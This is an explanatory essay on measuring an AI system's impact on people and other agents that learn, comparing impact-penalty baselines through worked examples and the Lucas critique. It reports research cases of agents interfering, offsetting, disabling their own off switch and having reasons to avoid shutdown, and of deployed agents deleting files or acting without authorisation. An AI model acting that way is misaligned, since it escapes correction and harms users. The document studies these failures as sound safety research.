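# Measuring an AI's impact on other agents that are learning and adapting

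## Impact, baselines and learning agents

An AI system's impact on other agents is the difference it makes to what they do, what they want and what they can still achieve. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a firm or another program. Researchers usually measure impact by comparing the world as it is with the world as it would have been without the AI, and quantifying the difference. This works reasonably well for objects such as vases and furniture. It becomes ambiguous when the AI affects agents that learn, because they change their behaviour in response to the AI and would have learned something else without it.

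Suppose a social network uses a recommender, a program that chooses which posts each user sees. For a year the recommender shows users certain accounts, and many users start to follow them. The company then switches the recommender off for a random half of its users, who then see only posts from accounts they follow, newest first. Two months later an analyst finds that the two halves read much the same accounts and hold much the same opinions, so the measured effect is about zero. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, found this pattern on the social network X, where users kept following accounts the algorithm had led them to.

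The experiment in this example was run correctly, but it misses part of the recommender's impact. Write h for the effect of what the users learned during the year, c for what the recommender adds while it is running, and b for everything else. If these add up, the outcome is b + h + c in the half with the recommender and b + h in the half without it. The difference is c, but the recommender's whole impact is h + c. The h cancels because it is present in both halves. A larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of c. To estimate h, the analyst needs people who never had the recommender, or a good model of what such people would be like. The general problem is called persistence, meaning that an adaptation survives after its cause has gone.

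### Agents, policies and games

Most of the formal work takes its terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. A state, s, describes the situation at one moment. A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The agent receives a number called a reward at each step and aims for a large total over time, often with later rewards counting for less.

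The standard model of several agents acting in the same world is the stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. At each step, every agent chooses an action and receives its own reward. The next state depends on the current state and on all the agents' actions, not just the AI's.

The point matters for measurement, and the case of one AI and one person is enough to see why. The AI takes action a. The person takes action b with probability π_P(b | s). The next state s′ then follows with probability T(s′ | s, a, b). If the AI's designers treat the person as part of the environment, the probabilities they observe are

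p(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_P(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b).

The person's policy is part of p. While she keeps that policy, the designers lose nothing by not modelling her separately. When she revises it, p changes, even though T, the part that describes how the world works, stays the same. Researchers call this non-stationarity, meaning that an agent's environment keeps changing because other agents in it are learning. If the designers compute a comparison world from last year's p, the person in it follows the policy she had last year.

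### Side effects and the impact penalty

A side effect is a change that an AI causes but that its task did not require. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with two robots. One has to cross a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The other has to make an omelette. By default, the first will break the vase and the second will break eggs. Breaking the vase is a side effect because the robot could walk around it, whereas making an omelette requires breaking eggs.

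Deployed systems now produce side effects with higher stakes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 207 incidents and exploits in which AI agents overwrote, deleted or leaked files, and 42% involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. *ClashBench* (2026) tests whether agents succeed at their tasks by interfering with useful work on the same machine. Developers respond partly with rules, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave. It requires the assistant to minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones, and to prefer approaches that cause little disruption to users and non-users. Its examples of side effects include deleting files, sending emails and spending money.

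Examples cover what their writers thought of. The impact penalty is an attempt at something more general, a single number to subtract from the reward for the task. In the form that Krakovna and colleagues give it, the agent receives at each step

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁).

Here r is the task reward, sₜ₊₁ is the state that actually results, and s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state to which it is compared. The deviation measure d expresses the difference between these two states as a number, and the weight β sets how heavily impact is penalized.

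Some invented numbers show how β separates the vase from the eggs. Suppose the direct path is worth 10, the detour is worth 9, and breaking the vase counts as a deviation of 1. The robot takes the detour when 10 − β is less than 9, so when β is more than 1. Suppose the omelette is also worth 10, doing nothing is worth 0, and breaking the eggs again counts as a deviation of 1. The robot cooks when 10 − β is more than 0, so when β is less than 10. Any β between 1 and 10 therefore makes the robot avoid the vase and still cook the omelette. This works without a definition of "necessary" because sparing the vase gives up only 1 unit of value, while sparing the eggs gives up all 10.

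The baseline and the deviation measure are separate choices, and either can go wrong on its own. The baseline may be the world as it was when the AI started, as it would be if the AI had never acted, or as it would be if the AI had skipped only its latest action. The deviation measure may record only whether the AI can still get back to the baseline, in which case one broken vase scores the same as a hundred, or it may count how many possibilities the AI has closed off.

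Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) argue in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that such a crude device might work because people have already arranged most environments to suit themselves, so a large change is more likely to be bad than good. They caution that some impact is neutral or welcome, and that "doing nothing", the usual basis for a baseline, is a poor standard of safety for an AI driving a car on a motorway. Victoria Krakovna pointed out on the podcast AXRP that the real world, unlike toy environments, usually has no well-defined action that does nothing.

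### Reacting and learning

Two of the three baselines are counterfactuals, meaning they describe what would have happened if something had been different. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023), which combines the theory of causation with game theory, breaks a counterfactual question into two steps. The analyst first takes into account what actually happened, then changes one thing and works out the consequences. For the social network, the analyst would ask which accounts a user who follows these forty would follow if the recommender had never run. Nobody can observe the answer, so it has to come from assumptions about how she responds to what she sees, including how she learns.

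A learning agent is one whose policy changes with experience according to some rule. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) writes this rule as a function σ from the agent's history (everything it has done and observed so far) to a probability distribution over policies. People fit this description loosely, while some software fits it exactly. AlphaGo's policy was already fixed when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool that handles more than 400 million requests a day, is still learning. It goes through a cycle of deployment and data collection every one and a half to two hours, and the data are used for the next update. A second AI that shares a market or a codebase with Cursor Tab is therefore operating alongside a learning agent.

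An agent can respond to an AI without learning. A driver who brakes because a self-driving taxi has pulled out in front of her is reacting. Her policy already included braking in that situation, and it hasn't changed. If taxis repeatedly block the high street in the mornings and she starts taking the ring road even when the high street is clear, her policy has changed. A rough test is to put the agent back in the old situation and see whether the old behaviour returns.

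An example from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows how much this matters for a measurement. A mouse stands on the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips in the opposite direction. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. A mouse that has learned this goes right, and finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

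Suppose somebody swaps the odds, so that the cheese is on the right with probability 0.1. If the swap lasts for one round, the mouse can't learn about it in time, so it goes right as usual and its chance of getting the cheese falls to 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3. If the swap is permanent, the mouse learns to go left, and after some rounds with less cheese its chance returns to 0.7. The swap therefore lowers the mouse's chance by 0.4 per round under its old policy and not at all under its new one.

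The line between reacting and changing policy is less firm than these cases suggest. In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) treat an agent as a function from complete histories to actions. On that view the driver has always had one policy, which is to take the high street until it has been blocked often enough and then take the ring road. They also prove that any agent in any environment can be described as switching among other policies, using any of infinitely many sets of them. Whether the driver "changed her policy" therefore depends on which policies the analyst takes as basic. In practice, analysts can usually settle this by choosing a time scale. With the mouse, the policy operates within a round and learning happens between rounds. But two analysts who choose differently can disagree about what the AI changed even if they agree on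 every observed action.

Measuring impact on a learning agent also requires deciding what counts as part of the agent. Kenton and colleagues point out that a thermostat will not adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, though its designers would have built a different thermostat had they known. Likewise, a pricing program may be fixed between updates, so that over a week it only reacts to its surroundings. But if the firm that owns it retrains it every quarter, the program and the firm together learn over the course of a year.

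### Circumstances, policy and preferences

An AI can change another agent's circumstances, policy or preferences, and these changes can look identical from outside. Suppose a map app causes a diner to stop going to her usual restaurant. The app may have sent so many people there that she can't get a table. It may have kept the restaurant full for months, until she got into the habit of booking elsewhere. Or it may have steered her towards spicier cooking for so long that she no longer enjoys the old menu. An analyst who counts visits would see the same drop in all three cases.

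The three cases differ once the company withdraws the app. In the first, the crowd thins and she returns at once. In the second, she stays away until something prompts her to try again. In the third, she may try again and be disappointed. Changed circumstances reverse when the state does, but changes in policy and preferences can persist.

The usual models represent the state and the policy but hold each agent's reward function fixed, so they can't represent changes in preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) adds a parameter θ for the person's current preferences, which the AI's actions can influence, and writes the reward as R_θ. The same meal can then be worth a great deal under R_θ and little under R_θ′. A recommender is the obvious application, and Behdin and colleagues use one as their example of a system that alters its own environment, since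 users' preferences shift as it keeps suggesting certain content.

One kind of change can also cause another. A lasting change in circumstances tends to change an agent's policy, as it did for the driver, and new preferences normally lead to new behaviour. But behaviour can change without a change in preferences. The driver on the ring road still wants to get to work quickly, as she always has.

### What the formula leaves open

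Anyone who applies r − β · d to a world with learners has to decide what the other agents do in the comparison world. They may keep their current policies (a fixed-policy counterfactual) or revise them to suit the changed situation (an adapted-policy counterfactual). In the mouse example, one choice gives 0.4 and the other gives zero. The period also matters, because a week after the company switches off the recommender its users still behave as they learned to, but five years later they may not.

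Another question is who is responsible for how the other agents respond. If taxis push the driver onto a quiet residential street and she wakes the residents, the noise results from both the taxis' actions and her own choice. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) measures how much of an action's effect comes through the behaviour of selected other agents, and finds that this share is often large.

Whether a change counts as harm also depends on somebody's preferences. On AXRP, Krakovna thought it was probably impossible to build an impact measure that is both value-neutral and useful. She mentioned an example from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. The spill is trivial unless there was something special about that water. In a static world, it may be enough to ask the people affected. If the AI has changed what they want, their answer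 depends on when they are asked, and the diner would judge whether she has lost anything differently by her old taste than by her new one.

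## How adaptation defeats the standard baselines

The penalty r − β · d needs a baseline state s′ₜ at every time step t. Krakovna and colleagues define the three usual ones with the help of a "no-op", an action that has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step:

- The starting-state baseline is s′ₜ = s₀, the state in which the agent began. It stays the same for as long as the agent runs.
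- The inaction baseline is s′ₜ = sₜ⁽⁰⁾, the state the world would be in at time t if the agent had taken the no-op at every step since s₀.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is s′ₜ = sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, the state at time t if the agent had followed its actual policy for t − 1 steps and then taken the no-op once.

The number in brackets is the time at which the agent stops acting in the comparison world. All three baselines have known faults even when nobody in the environment learns. Learning makes some of these faults worse and adds others.

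### Sushi, vases and an open door

Krakovna and colleagues used gridworlds, small simulated boards on which an agent moves one square at a time, to demonstrate the faults. In one of them, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square further after each of the agent's moves, and a hungry person eats it at the end of the belt. The agent earns its reward by reaching a goal square. It can take the sushi off the belt on the way without losing any time, but the task gives it no reason to. However, once the person has eaten, the world can't return to its starting state, s₀, so an agent with the starting-state baseline can lower its penalty by removing the dish. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

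In another gridworld, the belt carries a vase that breaks if it reaches the end, and the agent earns its reward by taking the vase off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so a broken vase brings the world closer to the inaction baseline. An agent with this baseline therefore takes the vase off, collects the reward, and then puts the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting.

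The experiment tested each of the three baselines with each of three deviation measures. Unreachability measures how hard it is for the agent to return to the baseline state, relative reachability measures how much access to possible states in general the agent has lost, and attainable utility measures how much its ability to pursue a set of other goals has changed. A third gridworld tested the deviation measures more than the baselines. In it, the agent has to push a box out of its way, and the quickest route leaves the box permanently stuck in a corner. For each combination, the researchers trained a simple learning agent for 10,000 episodes and kept the best of eight values of β.

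| Deviation measure | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Failed box | Failed box, and vase in one of two versions | Failed box |
| Relative reachability | Failed sushi | Failed vase in three of four versions | Passed all three |
| Attainable utility | Failed sushi | Failed vase in one version, mixed result in the other | Passed all three |

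Two of these passes are weaker than they look. Unreachability passed the sushi test with the starting-state baseline only because the agent can't return to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty stays at its maximum and doesn't affect the agent's choices. The one version of relative reachability that passed every test with the inaction baseline, a version that ignores delays and counts only losses, failed in a fourth gridworld, where the agent disabled its own off switch. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 out of 1 on the sushi test and 0.98 on the vase test, so the penalty itself caused most of the bad behaviour in those two tests.

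That left stepwise inaction as the preferred baseline, and people still choose it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it because it doesn't penalize the same action several times and doesn't penalize an agent for doing nothing. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the attainable utility penalty by adjusting its weight while the system runs.

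Stepwise inaction can miss delayed effects. Suppose an agent drops a vase from a tall building. By the time the vase hits the pavement, the agent is taking a different action, and skipping that action wouldn't save the vase. The usual fix is an inaction rollout. At each step, the agent simulates a run of no-ops from both the actual state and the baseline state, then compares the two futures. Just after the drop, the vase breaks in the first future and stays whole in the second, so the agent is penalized for the breakage as soon as it lets go.

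Even with rollouts, an agent may have no incentive to prevent damage that its earlier action will cause. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the rollout predicts the breakage. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent then closes the door. Once it is outside, the vase breaks by default, so the agent has no incentive to prevent the breakage.

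Closing the door is also offsetting, but it is desirable. An agent should undo an effect that was only a means to completing the task, such as the open door, but not one that was the point of the task, such as the rescued vase. Stepwise inaction removes both kinds of offsetting. The 2020 paper therefore returns to the inaction baseline, which does prevent interference. In the sushi gridworld, an agent rewarded for keeping future tasks possible interfered 0.64 times per episode without a baseline and 0.05 times with one. To stop the agent from putting the vase back, the paper suggests giving the agent the task reward for as long as the vase is safe. Lindner and colleagues consider offsetting unsolved. They object that many tasks have no finished state to reward, that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent overlook the harm that comes with the finished state, and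 that an agent receiving continuing reward has a reason to avoid being switched off.

*Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* shows that, under all three baselines, an agent may also sacrifice reward to block some of its own future moves, including moves it would never make, just because having fewer options lowers its penalty.

### A worker who learns

In these gridworlds, the person at the end of the belt eats whatever arrives and never changes. Suppose instead that a warehouse worker walks to the packing area through a short aisle with probability x, and otherwise takes a longer route. Each day, x moves halfway towards 0.2 if a robot works in the short aisle, and halfway towards 0.8 if it doesn't. x starts at 0.4, and the robot works in the short aisle for four days.

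| Day | x with the robot | x if the robot had never come | x if the robot had skipped only that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | – |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.225 | 0.75 | 0.525 |
| 4 | 0.2125 | 0.775 | 0.5125 |

Let the deviation measure be the plain difference in x. After day four, the robot's impact on the worker is then:

- 0.1875 with the starting-state baseline (0.4 − 0.2125);
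- 0.5625 with the inaction baseline (0.775 − 0.2125);
- 0.30 with the stepwise inaction baseline (0.5125 − 0.2125);
- 0 if the analyst takes the robot away and holds the worker's habit fixed.

All four figures come from the same robot, the same worker and the same exactly known learning rule, so more data wouldn't bring them closer together.

The starting-state figure is low because it leaves out what the worker would have learned. He was learning to use the short aisle most of the time, and the robot reversed that trend. If he had started at x = 0.1, the comparison would have the wrong sign. His x would have risen to about 0.19 with the robot, so the robot would seem to have encouraged him to use the aisle, although he would have reached about 0.76 without the robot.

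This baseline also rewards the robot for getting in the worker's way. If the robot stays out of the aisle for four days, the worker ends at 0.775 and the deviation is 0.375, twice the deviation when the robot blocks him every day. A robot that entered the aisle on two days out of three could keep him at an average of 0.4 indefinitely, where the penalty is smallest. This is the sushi problem again, except that here the robot is rewarded for preventing the worker from learning.

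The inaction baseline does account for what he would have learned, and 0.5625 is the best measure of how much his habit differs because of the robot. Using it as a penalty, though, encourages offsetting. Suppose the short aisle is dangerous and the robot's task is to get the worker out of the habit of using it. After earning its reward, the robot could reduce its penalty by luring him back. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out that undoing old changes can do serious harm because people may have made decisions based on them. By then, the worker may have moved his locker to the other side of the building. As a compromise, they suggest restarting the inaction baseline every so often, so that the agent undoes its recent effects but leaves older changes alone. Delayed effects that fall outside the window, such as a slow learner's adaptation, then escape the penalty.

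With stepwise inaction, the robot gets a penalty of 0.30 on each of the four days. The worker moves halfway towards 0.2 instead of halfway towards 0.8, and because those targets are 0.6 apart, the difference is 0.3 wherever he starts. The last day's penalty is less than the whole effect because the worker in that day's comparison world starts at 0.225, a habit that the robot gave him. But the four penalties add up to 1.2, which is more than twice the whole effect and more than 1, the most a probability can change.

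This happens because the worker forgets half of each day's lesson by the next day. The robot causes a difference of 0.30 each day, and on day four 0.0375 remains from day one, 0.075 from day two, 0.15 from day three, and the full 0.30 from day four. These add up to 0.5625, the inaction figure. The stepwise penalty counts each action only once, but at its full initial size, as if the effect never wore off. After 20 days the stepwise penalties would total 6.0, although the difference itself can never exceed 0.6.

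Adding inaction rollouts makes the result depend on what the simulated worker does after the robot stops. If he keeps learning, the gap of 0.30 between the two simulated futures halves every day. Krakovna and colleagues take a weighted average over all future steps, in which each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before. With a fraction of 0.9, the day's penalty is about 0.055. If the simulator treats his habit as a fixed part of the building, the gap never shrinks and the penalty stays at 0.30.

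### Taking the robot away

An analyst who distrusts simulated workers could experiment. She takes two groups of workers who have had the robot for four days, removes it from one group's aisle, and compares them k days later. Where the robot stays, x is 0.2 + 0.0125 · 0.5ᵏ. Where it has gone, x is 0.8 − 0.5875 · 0.5ᵏ. The difference is

0.6 · (1 − 0.5ᵏ).

She therefore finds no effect on the day of the removal, 0.30 a day later, 0.45 after two days and 0.5625 after four. The one-day figure matches the stepwise baseline, and the four-day figure matches the inaction baseline. They match because these workers unlearn as fast as they learn and their starting point doesn't affect the difference. Under these conditions, removing the robot for as long as it was there is enough to measure its effect.

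Suppose instead that the workers never relearn, perhaps because the long way round has become automatic and nobody checks whether the short aisle is free. Then x stays at 0.2125 without the robot and falls towards 0.2 with it, so the two groups never differ by more than 0.0125, however long the analyst waits. The users of X who kept following the accounts its algorithm had led them to are more like these workers than like the ones who relearn.

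A result near zero after a long wait can therefore mean either that the robot never affected the workers or that it changed them permanently. In the second case, as with the recommender, the change cancels because both groups share it.

### What counts as doing nothing

The meaning of the robot's absence is often less clear than it has been so far. Lindner and colleagues note in passing that early proposals imagined a world in which nobody deploys the agent, while later work imagines an agent that is present but takes no-ops, and that an agent's mere presence can change things. A robot switched off in the middle of the short aisle blocks the worker just as well as a working one. Its impact is zero when measured against four days of no-ops, but 0.5625 when measured against a warehouse that never bought it.

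In a moving car, doing nothing (the no-op) leads to a crash, and a penalty measured against a crash misses smaller harms. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that spills coffee while driving on a winding road and receives no penalty. By the same standard, every human driver has an enormous effect on everyone nearby just by staying awake. The inaction baseline avoids this problem if the car never leaves the garage, but not if the agent took over from a human at speed, because the comparison then starts on the road. If the analyst applies this baseline to each driver in turn, or to a whole fleet of self-driving taxis, she compares today's traffic with emptier roads than anyone has seen. Those roads wouldn't stay that empty, because some people who now take the train would notice and start to drive.

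Researchers disagree about what the baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues hold that it should describe a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) hold that it should describe whatever happens by default, good or bad, because its only purpose is to filter out events that the AI didn't cause. Agents that learn complicate this because the default itself then depends on what the AI has done before.

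For example, a parking sensor beeps when the car gets close to something, and after a few months the driver stops looking over her shoulder. One day the sensor stays silent and she reverses into a post. The sensor prevents an accident almost every time it beeps if the baseline is silence, but it may prevent hardly any compared with a car that never had a sensor, because the driver would still be looking. The sensor's designers treat silence as a no-op, but the driver takes it to mean the way is clear because the sensor has been reliable.

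Impact can be measured against what people expected the AI to do instead of against a no-op, but this baseline shifts when learners form their expectations from the AI's own behaviour. Under this measure, normal driving has almost no impact and a driver who falls asleep has a great deal, as most people would say. But by the end of the first week the worker expects to find the robot in his way, so by the same measure the robot no longer has any impact on him.

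People may also respond to the AI's absence by replacing it. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, define the baseline as a world in which the AI was never switched on, and note in a footnote that its builders would probably try again. If the warehouse manager would have bought an identical robot the same morning, the worker ends at 0.2125 in both worlds and the robot's impact is zero. If the replacement would have taken two days to arrive, he ends at 0.325 in the comparison world and the impact is 0.1125. If the builders of a dangerous AI would respond to a failed start by switching on a copy that does the same harm, the two worlds look alike and the penalty is small however bad the harm is.

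Recent work mostly settles the choice of baseline by stipulation. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the world without the agent its own table of transition probabilities, separate from the results of any action. This distinguishes an absent agent from an idle one and allows human activity to continue and improve things in the agent's absence. Someone still has to fill in the table, and the state has to include the worker's x, or the baseline will omit his learning. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which deals with insuring AI agents, lets a contract specify which action counts as the no-op. An action then has a side effect if it changes the probabilities for some listed item, such as a ledger or a database, and the agent can't cheaply reverse the change.

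Impact can also be judged without a comparison world. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) judges agents that handle email, calendars and support tickets by whether the user authorised what they did. Eleven models each attempted 201 tasks, and 15.2% of the runs included a violation. On tasks with ambiguous instructions, the rate was 38.8%. This is a practical way to catch a message sent to the wrong person, but it would miss the change in the warehouse worker's habit, because the manager authorised every one of the robot's trips.

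### Probabilities in place of single trajectories

Even if we agree on what "doing nothing" means, the comparison world has to be one particular course of events, and small causes can make it very different from the actual one. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Getting apricots instead of biscuits changes his mood, so he votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins by one vote. A measure that compares this history with the one where he got biscuits would count the breakfast as a major political event. Lindner and colleagues add that in a chaotic environment, nearly every action would appear to have a large impact. A strong penalty on impact would then stop the agent from doing anything, while a weak one would allow real damage.

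Armstrong and Levinstein propose comparing probabilities instead. Let X be the event that the AI comes on and ¬X the event that it doesn't, and arrange for chance to decide between them, for example by sending the start signal through an unstable gas that very occasionally blocks it. Describe the world by a long list V of coarse facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is the largest difference that the AI's presence makes to the probability of any combination v of these facts:

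R = max |P(V = v | X) − P(V = v | ¬X)|.

If the election is a coin toss with or without the AI, the breakfast adds almost nothing to R. Taking over the world's economy adds a great deal, because it would predictably disturb millions of facts.

In the worker example, comparing probabilities removes differences due to chance and keeps the worker's systematic response to the robot. Suppose there is no robot and an analyst simulates the worker twice at x = 0.4. The two runs disagree about which way he walks with probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, so comparing single runs finds a sizeable effect even though there is no robot to cause one. The probability is 0.4 in both runs, so the difference in probabilities is zero. When the robot is there for four days, the difference is 0.5625, as it should be.

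The repair relies partly on the AI being unable to predict the effects of its actions. If the AI could foresee that apricots would swing the vote, Alice's chances would differ between X and ¬X, and breakfast would be high-impact after all. Lindner and colleagues note more generally that as agents get better at prediction, the penalty rules out more of their ordinary actions. In 2021, they knew of no working penalty that compared probabilities. The insurance paper's definition compares them only one step ahead, which is too short for most learning.

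Averages can also hide interference. Krakovna and colleagues describe a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. They want the agent to leave the person alone in those cases and to avoid breaking the vase in the other 90%. But if the agent locked the person out and broke the vase itself 10% of the time, the probability of a broken vase would still be 10%. The interference would show up only in some other fact on the list, such as the locked door. Their preferred solution is to keep every chance event the same in both worlds, so that the person comes in both times or neither time. In a simulator, this means reusing the random seed, but they say it is unclear how to do this elsewhere.

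Comparing probabilities does little to address people's reactions to the AI itself, as opposed to its decisions. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that the mere news that the AI had done something could influence economic policy or later AI development, in which case no useful action would be low-impact. They suggest hiding from people whether the AI is on, so that any effect has to come from its decisions. That could work for a sealed machine that outputs one message, but a recommender or a warehouse robot has an effect only because people encounter it.

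Estimating P(V | ¬X) still requires a model of how people would have behaved. For the worker, a model in which he learns gives a probability of 0.775 and an impact of 0.5625. A model that keeps his habit from the first morning gives 0.4 and an impact of 0.1875, and one that uses his current habit gives 0.2125 and no impact. These impacts are three of the four figures from before, now expressed as differences between probabilities.

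## Whether the others' policies are held fixed

In the warehouse, the robot's impact on the worker was 0.5625 if, without the robot, he would have learned to use the short aisle, and zero if he would have kept his current habit. The two figures rest on different assumptions about what other agents do when the AI's behaviour changes. Here π denotes the policies the other agents actually have, and I denotes the change the analyst imagines, such as removing the robot.

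- In the fixed-policy counterfactual, I happens and the others keep π.
- In the adapted-policy counterfactual, I happens and the others have new policies π′, which suit a world with I in it.

An analyst answers a fixed-policy question by working out how everyone behaves in the original situation and then altering the situation. For an adapted-policy question, she alters the situation before working out how everyone behaves. Hammond and colleagues call these post-policy and pre-policy questions, because the change comes after or before the agents choose their policies. They point out that the distinction depends on what the agents know, although the names suggest timing. A driver who hears that the taxis are leaving the high street can change her route on the first morning, but one who doesn't hear may stay on the ring road for months.

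The fixed-policy counterfactual suits a brief or unnoticed change, such as a robot breaking down for an hour, while the adapted-policy counterfactual suits a lasting one. Analysts make mistakes when they use data about one counterfactual to answer a question about the other.

### The Lucas critique

Economists ran into this problem when forecasting the effects of government policy. They fitted large statistical models to past data on incomes, prices and investment, then compared policies by running the same fitted model under each. In 1976, Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that such comparisons were invalid, however well the models forecast the next few months.

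The models had the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ),

where y is the state of the economy, x is what the government does, ε is random shocks, and θ is a list of numbers estimated from the data. Those numbers describe how people and firms behave, for instance how much of their income they spend. But people choose their behaviour to suit the policy they live under. If λ describes the government's policy rule, then θ is really θ(λ), and it changes when the rule does. The person's policy was hidden in the same way inside the probabilities p(s′ | s, a) that an AI's designers observe.

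Lucas's best-known example is the Phillips curve, a statistical relation between inflation and employment or output. It seemed to show that governments could raise output by accepting more inflation. In Lucas's model, a seller who sees her own price rise can't tell whether her product has become more popular or all prices have gone up. She assumes it is a bit of both and produces more. Suppose inflation is usually 2% and one year it reaches 4%. The surprise raises output, so higher inflation and higher output appear together in the data. If the government then aims for 4% every year, sellers come to expect it, and the extra output disappears.

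Lucas also estimated how large such errors could be. An earlier study had forecast the effect of a tax credit for firms that buy equipment, on the assumption that firms would expect the credit to be permanent. Governments often use these credits temporarily, to fight recessions, and a firm that expects a credit to end has a good reason to buy now. In Lucas's model, switching the credit on increases the amount of equipment that firms want in proportion to

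1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ).

Here r is the annual cost of capital and δ is the share of equipment that wears out each year. The probability that the credit will be on next year is p if it is on now and q if it is off now. Lucas took r = 0.14 and δ = 0.15. A permanent credit that nobody expected (p = 1, q = 0) then gives 0.29. A credit that is typically off for five years and on for one (p = 0, q = 0.2) gives 1.31, about 4.5 times as much, even though each firm receives the same discount.

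*Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* responds to the critique with a way to simulate policies in existing models while letting people's expectations adjust. Lucas thought such forecasts could work if the government followed a clear rule that people understood. If it instead made a series of unexplained decisions, people would learn about the change gradually and nobody could predict their response. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast citizens' responses "must take the latter into their confidence".

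### Decision rules as variables

Hammond and colleagues' causal games show which policies would change and why. Their main example is a version of a well-known game by the economist Michael Spence. A worker, who is either hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system sees whether she went, but not whether she is hard-working, and decides whether to offer her a job. The model has four parts:

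1. The ordinary variables are the worker's temperament, her choice about university, the firm's choice about hiring, and a payoff for each of them. Arrows show which variables directly affect which others. There is no arrow from temperament to hiring, because the hiring system can't see temperament.
2. Each ordinary variable gets an added variable that describes how its value comes about. For a choice, this is the agent's decision rule, such as "hire graduates only". Each agent here makes one choice, so its decision rule is its whole policy. For the other variables, it is a set of parameters, such as the share of workers who are lazy.
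3. Further arrows show what each decision rule depends on. The worker's rule depends on the firm's, since a degree is worth more if the firm hires only graduates. The firm's rule also depends on the worker's, since a degree tells the firm more if only hard-working people get one.
4. A rationality relation for each choice says which decision rules the agent might adopt, given everything that its rule depends on.

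The usual rationality relation is best response, where an agent adopts a rule that maximizes its expected payoff given the other agents' rules. When every agent's rule is a best response to the others', the rules form a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own rule.

To answer a fixed-policy question, the analyst changes the worker's action and leaves the firm's decision rule alone. To answer an adapted-policy question, she changes the worker's decision rule and then has to work out the firm's rule again, because an arrow leads from the worker's rule to the firm's.

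### The university lottery

In Hammond and colleagues' version, the worker gains 5 from getting a job. She loses 1 by going to university if she is hard-working and 2 if she is lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working person, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one. Half of all workers are hard-working.

If the firm thinks an applicant is hard-working with probability h, hiring her is worth 3h − 2(1 − h) and rejecting her is worth −h. Hiring is better when h is more than 1/3. The firm would therefore hire everyone if it knew nothing about them, because h would be 1/2. The game has three types of equilibrium:

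- Nobody goes to university, and the firm hires people without degrees. The worker gets 5.
- Half of the hard-working people go and no lazy people do. The firm hires all graduates and 4/5 of the rest. The worker gets 4 on average.
- Everyone goes, and the firm hires all graduates but at most 3/5 of any people without degrees. The worker gets 3.5 on average.

Hammond and colleagues then consider two interventions. In the first, somebody forces the worker to go to university without the firm's knowledge, and she gets −1.5 or 3.5, depending on the equilibrium. In the second, a lottery that the firm knows about sends a random half of all workers to university, and the worker gets 4.25. The lottery also sends fewer people to university, so the difference between these results doesn't isolate the effect of the firm's adaptation. To isolate it, we can run the same lottery with and without the firm's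 knowledge.

University costs 1.5 on average, so a lottery that sends half of all workers there costs the average worker 0.75. If the firm adapts, it realises that a degree no longer says anything about temperament and hires everyone, which gives the worker 5 − 0.75 = 4.25. If the firm keeps its old rule, her payoff depends on what that rule was:

| Before the lottery | Worker's payoff before | With the lottery, firm's rule fixed | With the lottery, firm adapts |
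|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody goes | 5 | 1.75 to 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Half of the hard-working go | 4 | 3.75 | 4.25 |
| Everyone goes | 3.5 | 1.75 to 3.25 | 4.25 |

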